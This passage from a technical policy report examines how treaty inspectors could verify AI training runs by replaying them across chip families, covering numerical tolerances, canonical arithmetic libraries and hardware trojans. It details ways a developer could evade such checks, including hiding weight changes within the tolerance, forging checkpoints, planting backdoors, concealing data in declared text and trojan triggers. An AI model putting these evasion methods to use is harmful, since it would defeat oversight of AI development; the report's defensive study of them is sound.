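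Part of the mismatch came from the chips' matrix units. When each company's own library did a matrix multiplication, more than 90 percent of the results differed. Fixing the order in which the software processed blocks of the matrix didn't help. Bypassing the matrix units and adding the numbers one at a time made all 15,552 results agree. Training that way would be far too slow, but the test shows an inspector can't remove the differences by matching software settings.

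The mismatch also affected later training. Fuadi and colleagues trained a small "student" model to copy the outputs of a larger one, first with the larger model running on Nvidia chips and then on AMD chips, using the same random seeds both times. The two students gave different answers to 431 of the roughly 14,000 questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

Pazienza (*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, 2026) tested more kinds of hardware in November, but only with a model that had already been trained. The model was AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. For each random seed, it produces five candidate structures and ranks them. Pazienza ran it on two generations of Google's TPU, three Nvidia GPUs and an Intel processor, with identical inputs, weights and seeds. The main comparison used 60 protein complexes with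 five seeds each.

Changing from one TPU generation to the other changed the top-ranked structure in 18.0 percent of the 300 predictions. Changing from the newer TPU to Nvidia's L4 did so in 20.7 percent. Software caused some of these changes, since recompiling the program on the same L4 platform changed the top-ranked structure in 7.3 percent of cases. Recompiling on the TPUs changed nothing. No structure was identical on any two platforms, but the differences were tiny. The attached molecule typically moved by 0.0165 ångströms between the two TPUs, about a ninth to a twelfth of the shift caused by a new random seed. The ranking changed so often because the best two candidates were usually almost tied.

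Near-ties could make the tolerance test less reliable than the bell curve suggests. Many large language models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which a small router sends each word to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts. In one such model, Fuadi and colleagues found that the router in the first layer chose the same experts on the Nvidia and AMD chips 99.5 percent of the time. During training, each mismatch would update different weights. An honest segment with many near-ties between experts might therefore land well outside the usual range of distances.

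Higher precision can shrink the noise, but mainly if both sides use it. Fuadi and colleagues switched only the AMD chip to 32-bit arithmetic. This cut the average squared error in the 8-billion-weight model's logits by 43 percent and took about three times as long, but the error went up in the mixture-of-experts model. Pazienza changed the precision on every accelerator, running the main part of AlphaFold 3 with 32-bit numbers and full-precision matrix products. The five accelerators then disagreed about the top structure in only 0.3 to 2.0 percent of predictions, and each run took about 50 percent longer. An inspector can't get this benefit alone, because the developer would have to use the slower arithmetic in the original training too.

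Alpay and Başaran checked matrix products on Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips by multiplying each product by random numbers, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole calculation. Two cards of the same Blackwell model agreed to the last bit. A Blackwell server card they had records for was no longer available, so they repeated its tests on an H200, a Hopper chip. All 20 error levels were within the tolerance. This is encouraging for an inspector who wants to check old work on a newer machine, but rounding differences don't have time to build up in a single multiplication as they do in training.

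### Training on Ascend and Nvidia

Chinese developers have compared training across platforms in order to move their work from one kind of chip to another. *MindVL* (2025) describes a model for images and text trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its developers fed hundreds of identical inputs to their Ascend software and to a reference version of the model, and the average error was within 0.005. They also compared the training loss, which measures how badly a model does on its training data, with that of tools used with Nvidia chips. Models trained on the same data with the Ascend software and with one of those tools scored within 1.5 points of each other on standard tests.

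Ant Group's Ling models provide two more cases, though the reports don't name the alternative chips. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the developers first made basic operations agree on both platforms, but the loss still followed noticeably different paths after they switched platforms. They also had to align the surrounding software, and they warned that small discrepancies can build up over many updates. They had more success with a later model. In *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the difference in loss between Nvidia's Hopper chips and other GPUs fluctuated around zero, with an average within one thousandth.

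These results suggest that developers can train equally good models on different chips. But an inspector needs to know how far apart the weights are after k updates from the same checkpoint. The published comparisons cover losses, outputs and test scores instead, so nobody could use them to set ε for a replay of an Ascend run on Nvidia machines.

#### Why matching losses prove little

The loss is a single number, and a model with billions of weights can reach the same loss in countless ways. Fang and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 until they stopped improving, using the same method and data and changing only the random starting weights and the random sampling of the data. The finished models were about 71 apart, though each was only about 55 from zero. Two unrelated sets of weights of that size would be about 78 apart. Near the end of training, one could hardly distinguish such models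 by their loss curves, but could do so immediately by comparing their weights.

A matching loss can hide an engineering fault. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how the loss diverged between two hardware platforms before the main run began. After the engineers aligned the model and its settings, the initial loss matched, but the backward pass still did not.

Forgers can also produce a convincing loss curve without doing the training. Choi and colleagues took a real model partway through training and blended its weights with those of the final model to make the checkpoints in between. They chose the blends so that the loss on held-out data followed the expected curve. A treaty party that wanted to add a small amount of forbidden data would have an easier job, since most of its training would be genuine.

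### Attacks on approximate replay

Jia and colleagues designed proof of learning so that faking a training record would take as much computation as training the model. To save computation, the inspector replayed only the largest updates in each pass through the data, assuming that a forged record would have to contain some unusually large ones.

Fang and colleagues defeated both parts of this check. If the tolerance is fixed and the forger knows it, the forger can declare a long series of changes, each much smaller than the tolerance. The replay also moves the weights very little, so the two results always agree to within the tolerance. If the forger knows that the inspector looks only at the largest updates, it can do real training for those and invent the rest.

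Fang and colleagues also found that some earlier attacks relied on generous settings. One attack worked with 100 updates between checkpoints and a tolerance that allowed the model to differ by 10 percent, but it failed when they made both numbers ten times smaller. So the inspector, not the developer, should decide how far apart the checkpoints are.

Their main remedy was to tie the tolerance to the size of the update, so that a segment passes only if the difference between the declared and replayed updates is smaller than either update. This stopped every attack known at the time. It also means the two updates can't point more than 60 degrees apart, because the difference is the shortest side of the triangle they form, and the angle opposite the shortest side is at most 60 degrees. This is a good test of whether somebody did the training at all, but it would be far too loose for a treaty,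 since a party could do all the declared training and add a secret change almost as large as the update.

#### The replies from Choi and colleagues

Choi and colleagues proposed several checks that work together against an opponent as well informed as a treaty party.

The developer first has to derive its random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of the data changes both. This makes it very hard to pick a convenient starting point or to design fake data that pushes the model toward a chosen result.

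The next check works because a model briefly memorizes the data it has just been trained on. If the declared data produced a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should do unusually well on that data. The inspector can test this with 1 percent of the data in every segment, which takes about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training. These tests exposed the blended checkpoints and a record that Choi and colleagues had assembled from two separate runs.

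The memory test can't find data that the developer didn't declare, since the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Replay did better when Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 and secretly added data to one of the run's 18 segments. They added 50 percent more ordinary text in one version and 5 percent computer code in another. In both cases, the weights moved suspiciously far during that segment, and the replayed weights were clearly farther from the declared ones than in honest repeats. But all the runs used Nvidia A40 GPUs, so the honest repeats were closer together than they would be on two different chip families.

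Choi and colleagues listed several attacks that their checks would miss. A developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments, or plant a backdoor by making a small direct change to the weights. The developer might also shrink a large change by secretly using a lower learning rate than declared. The seed method doesn't work for reinforcement learning. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data built to fool a partial replay as an open research problem.

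### Does committing in advance close the gap?

Early commitment helps the tolerance test catch an inspected party that invents a training history after the run, but it does much less to stop one that cheats during the run by steering its model within the margin.

The party commits to the data and settings and begins training. Halfway through a segment, it makes a secret change of size 0.7 to the weights, then finishes the segment, saves the checkpoint and sends the inspector the hash. Every hash will match its file, because the party made the change before saving the checkpoint. When the inspector replays the segment with the declared data, the result is about 1.2 from the declared checkpoint, and the segment passes.

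Alpay and Başaran measured a similar effect in their check of matrix products. When a forger knew the check's random numbers in advance, a product with an error half the size of the correct answer passed. The check rejected it when the numbers came from a hash of the answer, because the forger then had to commit to an answer before learning them. Even then, an error could pass if it was smaller than the tolerance, which on the H200 was 0.1 percent of the output in a 16-bit format and 0.5 percent in an 8-bit one. They concluded that the room for an attack is equal to the tolerance.

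These changes can add up during training. Each replay starts from the declared checkpoint, which already includes any earlier tampering, so the inspector never measures the total. A change of 0.14 in every segment raises the distance only from 1.0 to 1.01, which even the average over 60 replays wouldn't reveal. After 10,000 segments, the party could have moved the model by 1,400 in a direction of its choice, if ordinary training didn't undo the changes.

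An inspector has some ways to fight back:

- **Longer segments** help against a small push that the party repeats at every update. If each push is 0.01, they add up to 1.0 over 100 updates, and the distance of 1.41 just fails. Over 25 updates they add up to only 0.25, which gives a distance of 0.56 and easily passes the tighter tolerance of 0.7. For a single change of 0.6, the shorter segment is the better test, because it fails there and passes in the longer one. The inspector should therefore vary the length.
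- **Comparing directions** can expose tampering that distances miss. If the facility averages the differences from 60 replays, unrelated noise shrinks to about 0.13 while a repeated change of 0.14 stays the same size. But honest noise may have a preferred direction too. Nvidia's matrix units cut off extra digits, for example, and a chip that rounds to the nearest value would differ from them in a consistent way.
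- **Secret tests** could extend to the choice of hardware. Shavit noted that the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods to itself. In the same spirit, an inspector could decide which chip family to use for a replay only after receiving the hashes, so the party couldn't calculate the result beforehand.

None of this prevents a party from making one small change in one segment. The harm such a change could do depends on the model, and the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave. A hidden change of this size may hardly matter for a rule about the total amount of training, but it could defeat the purpose of an inspection meant to enforce a ban on backdoors or on a particular kind of dangerous data.

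### Who gains from a noisier chip?

If honest runs on a pair of chip families end up 2.0 apart instead of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same method gives a tolerance of 2.8. The largest change that the inspected party could hide rises to 1.96, twice its earlier value, which helps a party that wants to cheat. If the treaty instead keeps a single tolerance of 1.4, the same party will fail almost every test even when it is honest. Each pair of families therefore needs its own tolerance ε, and a party with noisy chips will get a larger one.

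The noise depends on the pair of chips, so it doesn't automatically favor one country. If China replays American runs on Ascend and the United States replays Chinese runs on Nvidia, both inspectors have to allow about the same margin of error for similar models. One side has an advantage if only it can get the other's hardware. A Chinese inspector with the right Nvidia machines could demand an exact match from an American developer, while an American inspector without Ascend chips would have to allow a margin.

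A developer can also make its training noisier without changing chips, by using software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive or a number format with fewer digits. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of a model's output words changed when it was split over four GPUs instead of two, and found that about 18 times as many changed in a 4-bit format as in the more common bfloat16. Such formats save a lot of money, so an inspector couldn't assume that a developer who used one was trying to hide something.

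A treaty could require deterministic software and set a limit on the noise. A developer whose chips exceeded the limit would have to provide matched hardware or help build an emulator. The parties could also reduce ε to zero by agreeing on arithmetic that gives the same bits on every chip, as Rhyner and colleagues did for 200 training steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs.

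## One agreed arithmetic for every chip

If every chip followed the same canonical arithmetic, an inspector could set the tolerance to zero and still choose which machines to use for the replay. An American inspector could replay a run from Huawei's Ascend chips on Nvidia GPUs, or even on ordinary processors, and compare two hashes. One cluster could then check every developer, whereas a facility with matched hardware might need 15 clusters. However, developers would have to use slower software for the whole run, including the parts nobody checks. An emulator that extended Hawkeye to whole training runs would give the inspector the same freedom without slowing the developer's training.

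Gensyn, a company that builds tools for spreading AI training across many computers, has written a library called RepOps that works this way. Its researchers used RepOps to train a complete language model, so there are now measurements of the overhead such a rule would add.

### What the rules have to cover

RepOps returns the same bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. The choices that Donaghy and colleagues made for it, and for the training software around it, show what a treaty would have to specify:

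| What the chips have to agree on | Gensyn's rule |
|---|---|
| Order of addition | Every chip adds the terms of a sum in the same order |
| Multiply-add | Always two separate instructions, which round twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Every chip treats them as zero, because Apple's GPUs do |
| Averages | Every chip multiplies by a reciprocal calculated in advance |
| Random numbers | Each number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence |
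| Order of the data | One fixed sequence, however many GPUs share the work |
| Sums across machines | A fixed order within each server and fixed pairs between servers |

A chip can still do much of its work in parallel when the order of addition is fixed. A matrix product with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million separate sums. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes an early version of RepOps that lets a chip compute all these sums at once, as long as it adds the terms of each sum in order from first to last.

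Even a small difference in how chips compute an average can change the result. An ordinary processor divides the sum by the number of items, while an Nvidia GPU multiplies the sum by the reciprocal of that number. If every value is rounded to two digits, 80 ÷ 3 gives 27, but 80 × 0.33 gives 26.

The data needs its own rule because training software normally divides it according to the number of GPUs, so a smaller cluster would process different batches. Gensyn numbers the pieces of text before assigning them to GPUs. Piece 60 goes to GPU 12 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 4 in a cluster of eight, but it belongs to the same update in both.

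These rules aren't enough, because the matrix units in AI chips also differ in how many digits they keep and how they round. Arun and colleagues assumed that all the hardware follows one standard for each operation, and limited their version to 32-bit numbers, where this is most often true. Rhyner and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't hold for the smaller formats developers now use for training.

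Whole numbers avoid the problem. An Nvidia GPU can multiply 8-bit integers in its matrix unit and add the products in a 32-bit total, which can hold up to about 2.1 billion. Each product is at most 16,384, so a sum of 5,632 of them, as in one layer of Gensyn's model, can't exceed about 92 million. The chip never has to round, so every order of addition gives the same answer.

### Finding the first operation that differs

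Suppose the inspector's machines and the inspected party's machines both claim to follow the agreed rules, but they produce different hashes for the same segment. At least one of them is wrong. Verde is a procedure that lets a neutral referee with a small computer find out which. For a segment of 100 updates, it might go like this:

1. Each side sends the referee a hash of its model after every tenth update. The hashes agree after update 40 and differ after update 50, so both sides rerun those ten updates and send a hash for each one. The first difference appears at update 47.
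2. Each side lists every operation in update 47, with hashes of the numbers that went into it and came out. Each side's hash for the update was itself calculated from this list, so neither side can now change its story. The referee looks for the first operation on which the lists differ.
3. If the two sides performed different operations, the referee checks which one belongs in the declared model. If their inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both sides agreed. If only the outputs differ, the referee does that one operation again.

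Arun and colleagues estimate that repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the memory and computation needed to run the model. Even the largest multiplications can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. The two sides do more work than this, but if they save 20 checkpoints at each stage, they rerun less than 6 percent of the original training.

Verde would protect an inspected party from false accusations, even if the inspector owned the replay machines. The inspector would have to point to a particular operation, and a third party could repeat it on a device simple enough for both sides to examine. The third party would see a small part of the model or its data, so the device would probably have to stay inside the replay facility.

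The guarantee holds only if at least one side is honest. If both sides submit wrong results that differ, the referee will catch one of them and may accept the other. Verde also requires bitwise reproducibility. Without it, two honest parties would get different results at the first large multiplication, and the referee's chip might produce a third.

### Open-1B, a training run that anyone can replay

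In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using 48 Nvidia H100s, eight to a server. The run took 29.5 days and 80,957 updates. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100th update, a hash for every update, and software for replaying any update on an Nvidia GPU, an x86 or ARM processor, or an Apple chip.

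Most of the matrix multiplications used 8-bit integers. Other parts of the model, including the normalization steps and the optimizer, stayed in floating point, so RepOps had to control the order of addition there.

The hashes were useful during the training itself. Engineering problems forced the team to restart from earlier checkpoints several times. Each time, they compared the hashes of the repeated updates with the original hashes to check that the restart had worked.

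#### How one device replays the work of 48

For most of the run, each update used 288 small batches of text, six for each GPU. Each GPU added up the changes computed from its six batches. The eight GPUs in a server then added their totals in order, from first to last. The servers then combined their totals in pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. They added the totals of the first two pairs together, then added the third pair's total to the result.

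A single device can work through the 288 batches one at a time and add the results in exactly this order. It doesn't have to hold all 48 GPUs' totals at once, because it can add most of them to a running sum immediately and store on disk the few it needs later. Then it applies the optimizer and compares its hash with the published one.

At the speed Gensyn's software reached on one server, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay one update and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore hope that many volunteers will each check a few updates. Under a treaty, the inspector would choose which updates to check. Rhyner and colleagues note that the Open-1B paper claims replay works on any number of devices, but reports no replay on a different number than the original run used.

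#### What it cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch, the most common training software, using the same model design and the same data:

| Servers (8 H100s each) | PyTorch in bf16, tokens per second | RepOps in bf16 | RepOps in 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 12.2 times slower | 6.8 times slower |
| 2 | 534,000 | 11.4 times slower | 6.5 times slower |
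| 4 | 923,000 | 10.1 times slower | 5.8 times slower |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 8.8 times slower | 5.2 times slower |

The gap narrows partly because PyTorch lost efficiency on the slow network between Gensyn's servers. With a faster network, RepOps in 8-bit integers might stay closer to 6.8 times slower. The table also leaves out the time spent hashing the model after every update, about 6 seconds. With hashing, the six servers were 6.7 times slower than PyTorch, though Gensyn expects to remove most of this extra time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs.

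Arun and colleagues had reported a much smaller slowdown for the early version of RepOps. Training a 1-billion-weight Llama model on one A100 took only 67 percent longer than ordinary training in 32-bit numbers. But 32-bit training is already slow. Developers normally use smaller formats that run on the chips' fast matrix units, and they would give up that speed under a treaty.

Open-1B also performed slightly worse than its bf16 twin. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 nats (natural-log units) higher, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 18 percent lower. The 8-bit format probably caused this, so training with RepOps in bf16 might avoid it, but would take 8.8 to 12.2 times as long as with PyTorch.

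#### What Open-1B leaves untested

Gensyn's software doesn't support Ascend chips, Google's TPUs or AMD's GPUs, so Open-1B provides little evidence about replay between American and Chinese hardware. The run was also tiny compared with those a treaty would cover, which can use tens of thousands of chips. Adding up results in the fixed order took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's usual method across two servers, but 3.5 times as long across six, partly because six isn't a power of two. Nobody has measured the delay for thousands of servers.

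Open-1B isn't a mixture-of-experts model, which would also require the software to break near-ties between experts identically on every chip and combine the experts' results in a fixed order. Gensyn wanted people to be able to check its run, and Donaghy and colleagues don't report testing the audit against a developer trying to pass off a false record.

### Getting the same bits at a lower cost

Rhyner and colleagues found a method with less overhead that lets the chip add numbers in any order. They trained in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which 32 numbers share a scale. Before scaling, each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Counted in halves, these are whole numbers no larger than 12, and the product of two of them is at most 144. A sum of 4,096 such products with the same scale is at most 589,824, which takes 20 binary digits. The GPU's running totals have 24,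 so the GPU doesn't need to round and any order gives the same result.

If the scales in a row differ greatly, the sum may need more than 24 digits. The CertiSum software checks for this with a quick test and recalculates doubtful results exactly. On educational web pages, 24 digits were enough for 99.2 percent of results.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 updates on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, using one GPU and then four. All the weights and optimizer states matched to the last bit. When they used the companies' own 4-bit libraries, the losses on the two chips differed starting at the first update, by as much as 20 percent. In a separate test on AMD chips, they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work several times during a run, and the results still matched.

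On AMD's chips, exact training took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than ordinary 4-bit training when the batches were large, and up to 77 percent longer when they were small. With large batches, it was at least as fast as training in bf16. Exact training on computer code took 16 to 22 percent longer than on web pages, mostly because of the extra checks and exact calculations.

This is much more encouraging for a treaty than a fivefold slowdown, but the evidence covers only 200 updates and four GPUs. The test across the two companies' chips also didn't split any sum between GPUs. CertiSum relies on the matrix unit keeping at least 24 digits while it adds, so somebody has to confirm this for each new chip. Huawei said in 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would support MXFP4, so they are an obvious choice for the next test.

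Rhyner and colleagues also compared earlier libraries. RepDL, an open-source library from Microsoft, fixes the order of addition and the rounding, but its developers tested it only with 32-bit numbers and reported no running times. ExBLAS, a library for scientific computing, computes exact sums by keeping a very wide running total, which can make matrix multiplication 16 times slower.

Developers could go further and use only integers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that runs trained models this way. A language model run with this software gave identical outputs on ARM and x86-64 processors, regardless of the number of threads. Training is harder because it must track very small changes to the weights, and Open-1B still needed floating-point numbers for that.

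### Who would write the standard?

RepOps in its present form couldn't serve as the treaty standard. Donaghy and colleagues call it a proprietary library, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want an inspection's result to depend on code that one company controls. A treaty would need a public specification that any chipmaker could implement, a set of conformity tests, and at least two independent implementations to show that the specification is unambiguous.

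Work on part of this has already begun. In February 2023, IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineering association IEEE, authorized project P3109 to standardize arithmetic for machine learning. The latest draft, IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026), specifies the exact result of each basic operation in formats as small as 4 bits. If a chipmaker claims to support an operation, its chip must return the specified result for every possible input. There are only 65,536 ways to pair two 8-bit numbers, so an inspector could test them all.

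But two chips could both conform to the draft and still disagree about a matrix multiplication. The draft defines a *dot product*, the sum of products that gives each number in the result, as an exact sum rounded once at the end. This is what replay needs, because the order of addition no longer matters. However, chipmakers don't have to provide dot products, and they can offer an approximate version if they give it a different name and declare its largest possible error. In one of the draft's examples, the declared limit is so wide that it guarantees almost nothing about the result for most inputs.

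Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff (2026), who edit the P3109 draft, write in *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* that it defines a family of formats. A treaty could choose one or two of these, require exact dot products and forbid approximations. It would still need its own rules for everything outside the project's scope, such as data order and sums across machines. The MXFP4 specification, from the industry group Open Compute Project, has a similar gap. Rhyner and colleagues point out that it lets each chipmaker decide the order of addition and the rounding.

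#### Could IEEE host it?

IEEE has the right experts. Its *currently active working groups and projects* page lists P3109 and a group working on the general floating-point standard that most computers follow. Engineers can apply to join through IEEE's *P3109* page, according to which the project aims to make machine-learning hardware, software and data easier to reuse. The project isn't meant for checking treaties, but its technical work overlaps a great deal with what that would require.

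China might not accept IEEE as the final authority. The association is based in New York, and in 2019 it briefly stopped Huawei employees from reviewing its papers because of American sanctions. The US government later changed its export rules so that companies could share technology with Huawei in standards work. The P3109 draft compares its formats with those of Nvidia, AMD, Tesla and several other Western companies, but not with Huawei's 8-bit format or any other Chinese one. The two governments could let IEEE engineers write the technical text and give the treaty body the power to adopt it.

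Revising the standard might be harder than writing it. P3109 was still an unapproved draft more than three years after it began, while chipmakers release new designs every year or two. If both governments had to approve each change, either could delay a format that suited the other's newest chips. Old versions would have to remain valid for runs that had used them, but keeping old software is much easier than keeping old chips.

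### Who loses most when everyone follows the weakest chip

Donaghy and colleagues' general rule for reproducible arithmetic is to make every machine behave like the least capable one, even if some could do better. An Nvidia GPU loses almost nothing by treating tiny numbers as zero, but it could lose much more by using an agreed number format.

Suppose one country's chips handle 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and another country's chips can't handle 4-bit numbers at all. If the treaty requires an 8-bit format, the first country's matrix multiplications take twice as long, while the second country's take no longer. This narrows the gap between the two countries, so the first would probably refuse the requirement, though the second might welcome it.

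A 4-bit standard might be fairer to parties with older chips than it sounds, because the whole numbers up to 12 in MXFP4 also fit into 8-bit integers. An older chip could in principle calculate the same exact products at its 8-bit speed. It would have to apply the shared scales separately, and nobody has shown how much that would slow it down.

The weakest chip may be a new one from Nvidia rather than an old or Chinese one. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips are much slower with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a standard based on Open-1B's integer arithmetic could hurt their owners more than owners of the older H100s.

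Governments would also argue about which chips belong on the list. A state that was falling behind could insist on keeping an outdated chip because it would hold everyone else back. The treaty could limit this by removing each chip from the list a fixed number of years after its release.

### A slower training run or a slow inspection?

Emulation avoids these arguments, because developers can use any arithmetic they like. Its cost depends on how much of the run the inspector replays. The table assumes a sample of 1 percent and counts everything in multiples of the computing time that the original run would normally take:

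| Method | Extra computing for the developer | Computing for the replay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps in 8-bit integers, 5.2 times slower | 4.2 | 0.05 | 4.25 |
| Exact 4-bit sums, 60.5 percent slower | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Exact 4-bit sums, 11.8 percent slower | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Emulation, 10,000 times slower | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Emulation, 100 times slower | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Emulation, 10 times slower | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

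RepOps needs far less compute than emulation at the 10,000-fold slowdown that Baker and colleagues reported. Emulation would need less compute than RepOps if its slowdown fell below about 425 times, and less than the exact 4-bit method if it fell below about 62 times, or 13 times in the best case for that method. An emulator that runs on AI accelerators might be fast enough, though nobody has built one for a whole training run.

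The inspector can also take a smaller sample. Sixty random checks will probably expose a developer that has falsified 5 percent of its updates, however many updates each check covers. If each check covers one update, 60 checks cover 0.006 percent of a run of a million updates. Emulating those 60 updates at a 10,000-fold slowdown takes 0.6 times as much computing as the original run, which is less than RepOps would add to the developer's computing. The developer would need to record a hash for every update, as Gensyn did, and be able to recreate the checkpoints before and after each update the inspector picks.

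The inspector has to replay the whole training run to be sure of catching a single falsified update. With RepOps, training and complete replay would together take about 10 times as much computing as an ordinary run, and with the exact 4-bit method they would take 2.2 to 3.2 times as much. Complete replay by emulation would take 10,000 times as much, so complete replay is conceivable only with a canonical arithmetic or matched hardware.

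Besides using more computing time, an agreed arithmetic can delay the developer. A run that normally keeps 20,000 chips busy for 90 days would take 468 days on the same chips with RepOps, or 101 to 144 days with exact 4-bit sums. Emulation doesn't delay the developer, but the inspector's answer may arrive long after the model is in use.

### Should developers have to pay for it?

The best reason to impose a canonical arithmetic is that it removes the room for cheating that a tolerance leaves. A developer couldn't hide even a tiny change in a segment that the inspector replays. Either side could check the other with chips it already trusts, and a referee could settle disagreements without deciding whose hardware to trust. A slowdown might also be acceptable in a treaty meant to slow AI development, if it affected all parties about equally.

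In return, developers would get results that are always the same, so engineers could tell a programming error from ordinary rounding and change the number of GPUs during a run without affecting the model. Identical results also help with reinforcement learning, where the software that generates a model's answers often rounds differently from the software that trains on them. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions one at a time, then repeated them in groups of four with the work split across four GPUs. Seven answers changed with ordinary deterministic software in bf16, and none did with CertiSum.

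These benefits don't come close to justifying Open-1B's fivefold slowdown. A slowdown that large would burden a large developer far more than the 20 percent that Shavit already thought would be hard to accept, and it would give the developer a strong reason to do some of its training in secret, where replay wouldn't detect it.

A fixed standard would also make it harder to correct mistakes. While developing Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues found that their 8-bit software was wrongly returning zeros for part of the attention calculation, and that another part of the method became unstable after about 2,000 updates. They fixed both problems, but under a treaty, each repair might need two rival governments to agree while thousands of chips stood idle.

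The exact 4-bit method could change this balance if its overhead stays below about 20 percent on large clusters and it works on Ascend. The parties could test this in a joint trial on a few hundred chips from each side before making any rule. In the meantime, they might require a canonical arithmetic only for the stages of training that worry them most. If those stages use 5 percent of a developer's computing, even RepOps would add only about 21 percent to the total. But a developer could still plant a backdoor in the other 95 percent, so the inspector would have to check that part with matched hardware, emulation or a tolerance.

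## Experiments on hidden tampering in chips

A rigged chip could spoil a replay even if untampered chips always produce the same result. A *hardware trojan* is a hidden change to a chip that alters what it does or leaks data from it. Someone could add one during design, while the design files are on their way to the factory, or during manufacturing. They could also swap the finished chip for a doctored copy before delivery.

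No published experiment has used a trojan to fake a training result on a data-center accelerator. Experiments on smaller chips, however, show how little circuitry a trojan needs and how hard it can be to find.

### What a trojan could do in a replay facility

A cheating party would benefit most from a trojan that causes a false match. If the rigged chip also compares the declared and replayed checkpoints, the trojan only has to change one bit, from fail to pass. If a separate trusted device does the comparison, as in the instructor-executor scheme, the trojan has to produce a complete set of weights that matches the false declaration.

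A false mismatch is much easier to cause, because any wrong number produces one. An inspector could use a trojan that causes mismatches to accuse an honest party. A cheating party might use one too, since a few unexplained failures in honest segments could discredit the facility before it replayed a falsified segment.

A trojan could also store the model's weights somewhere that survives the replay, or send them out by radio. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists stealing information, corrupting models and planting backdoors as possible uses of trojans in GPUs and TPUs. A leak doesn't have to change the result, so comparing checkpoints wouldn't reveal it.

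If a trojan were active all the time, the inspector's first test calculations might expose it. Most designs therefore include a trigger, a rare event that switches the trojan on. The inspected party supplies the checkpoint, data and code for the replay, so it could deliver a trigger without touching the machines. For example, the trigger might be a specific sequence of eight tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^40 possible eight-token sequences, so the inspector's test data would almost certainly not contain the trigger by chance.

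*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) demonstrates a hardware trojan that can be triggered by input alone. Spiking networks pass information in short pulses, somewhat like nerve cells. The trojan sits in one artificial neuron and is triggered by a particular pattern of pulses. An optimization program took about two minutes to find a 15-millisecond input that delivers this pattern to the neuron. Afterwards the neuron fires constantly, which can make the network misclassify later inputs. Spiking chips are very different from GPUs, but a replay facility would also have to accept inputs from someone who might know the trigger.

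### Can the inspected party hide the answer in its data?

The instructor-executor scheme withholds the declared result from the accelerator, so a trojan can't simply copy it. But Baker and colleagues warn that a party could encode a model or data in inputs that look harmless.

A segment of 100 updates, each using 10 million tokens, contains a billion tokens of training text, or about 4 gigabytes. A checkpoint for a model with 100 billion weights takes up at least 200 gigabytes, so the party can't hide the whole declared result in the text.

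Suppose a party secretly trained on 250 extra documents of 500 tokens each. A trojan with access to those documents could repeat the real training and arrive at the declared weights. The documents take up about 500 kilobytes, or 4 million bits, so the party could hide them in the declared text at a rate of one bit per 250 tokens. It could encode each bit by choosing between two spellings of a word, or between one space and two. The extra training would lengthen the replay by about 0.01 percent, which the inspector would be unlikely to notice.

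The starting checkpoint can carry even more data. The last bit of each of 100 billion weights gives 12.5 gigabytes in total. If the party altered those bits, an exact replay of the previous segment would reveal the change, but only if the inspector happened to pick that segment. A replay that allows small numerical differences would probably not detect it.

Withholding the answer still helps a great deal, because the trojan then has to find the hidden message, decode it and carry out extra training on all the chips that share the work. A handful of added transistors can't do that, but they might give control of the chip to a program hidden in the inputs, and that program could do the rest.

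The inspector can make a trigger harder to use by changing the inputs before they reach the accelerator. The trusted device could renumber the vocabulary at random and rearrange the matching parts of the model. This would scramble a trigger made of particular tokens, though a trigger in the weights might survive. Rearranging the model would also change the order of addition in some sums, so the parties would need arithmetic that gives the same answer in any order.

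The trusted device could also check the accelerator's matrix products with random numbers, as Alpay and Başaran did. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, this check takes about 1,400 times fewer operations than the multiplication. But the device would have to read all the matrices. It would also have to confirm that each calculation used the right inputs, because a trojan that secretly trained on extra documents could do every multiplication correctly.

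### Trojans that researchers have built

#### Changing the silicon but not the wiring

Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could fix a circuit's output permanently at 1 by using the wrong type of dopant in a few transistors. This change leaves the metal wiring and the visible shapes of the transistors the same.

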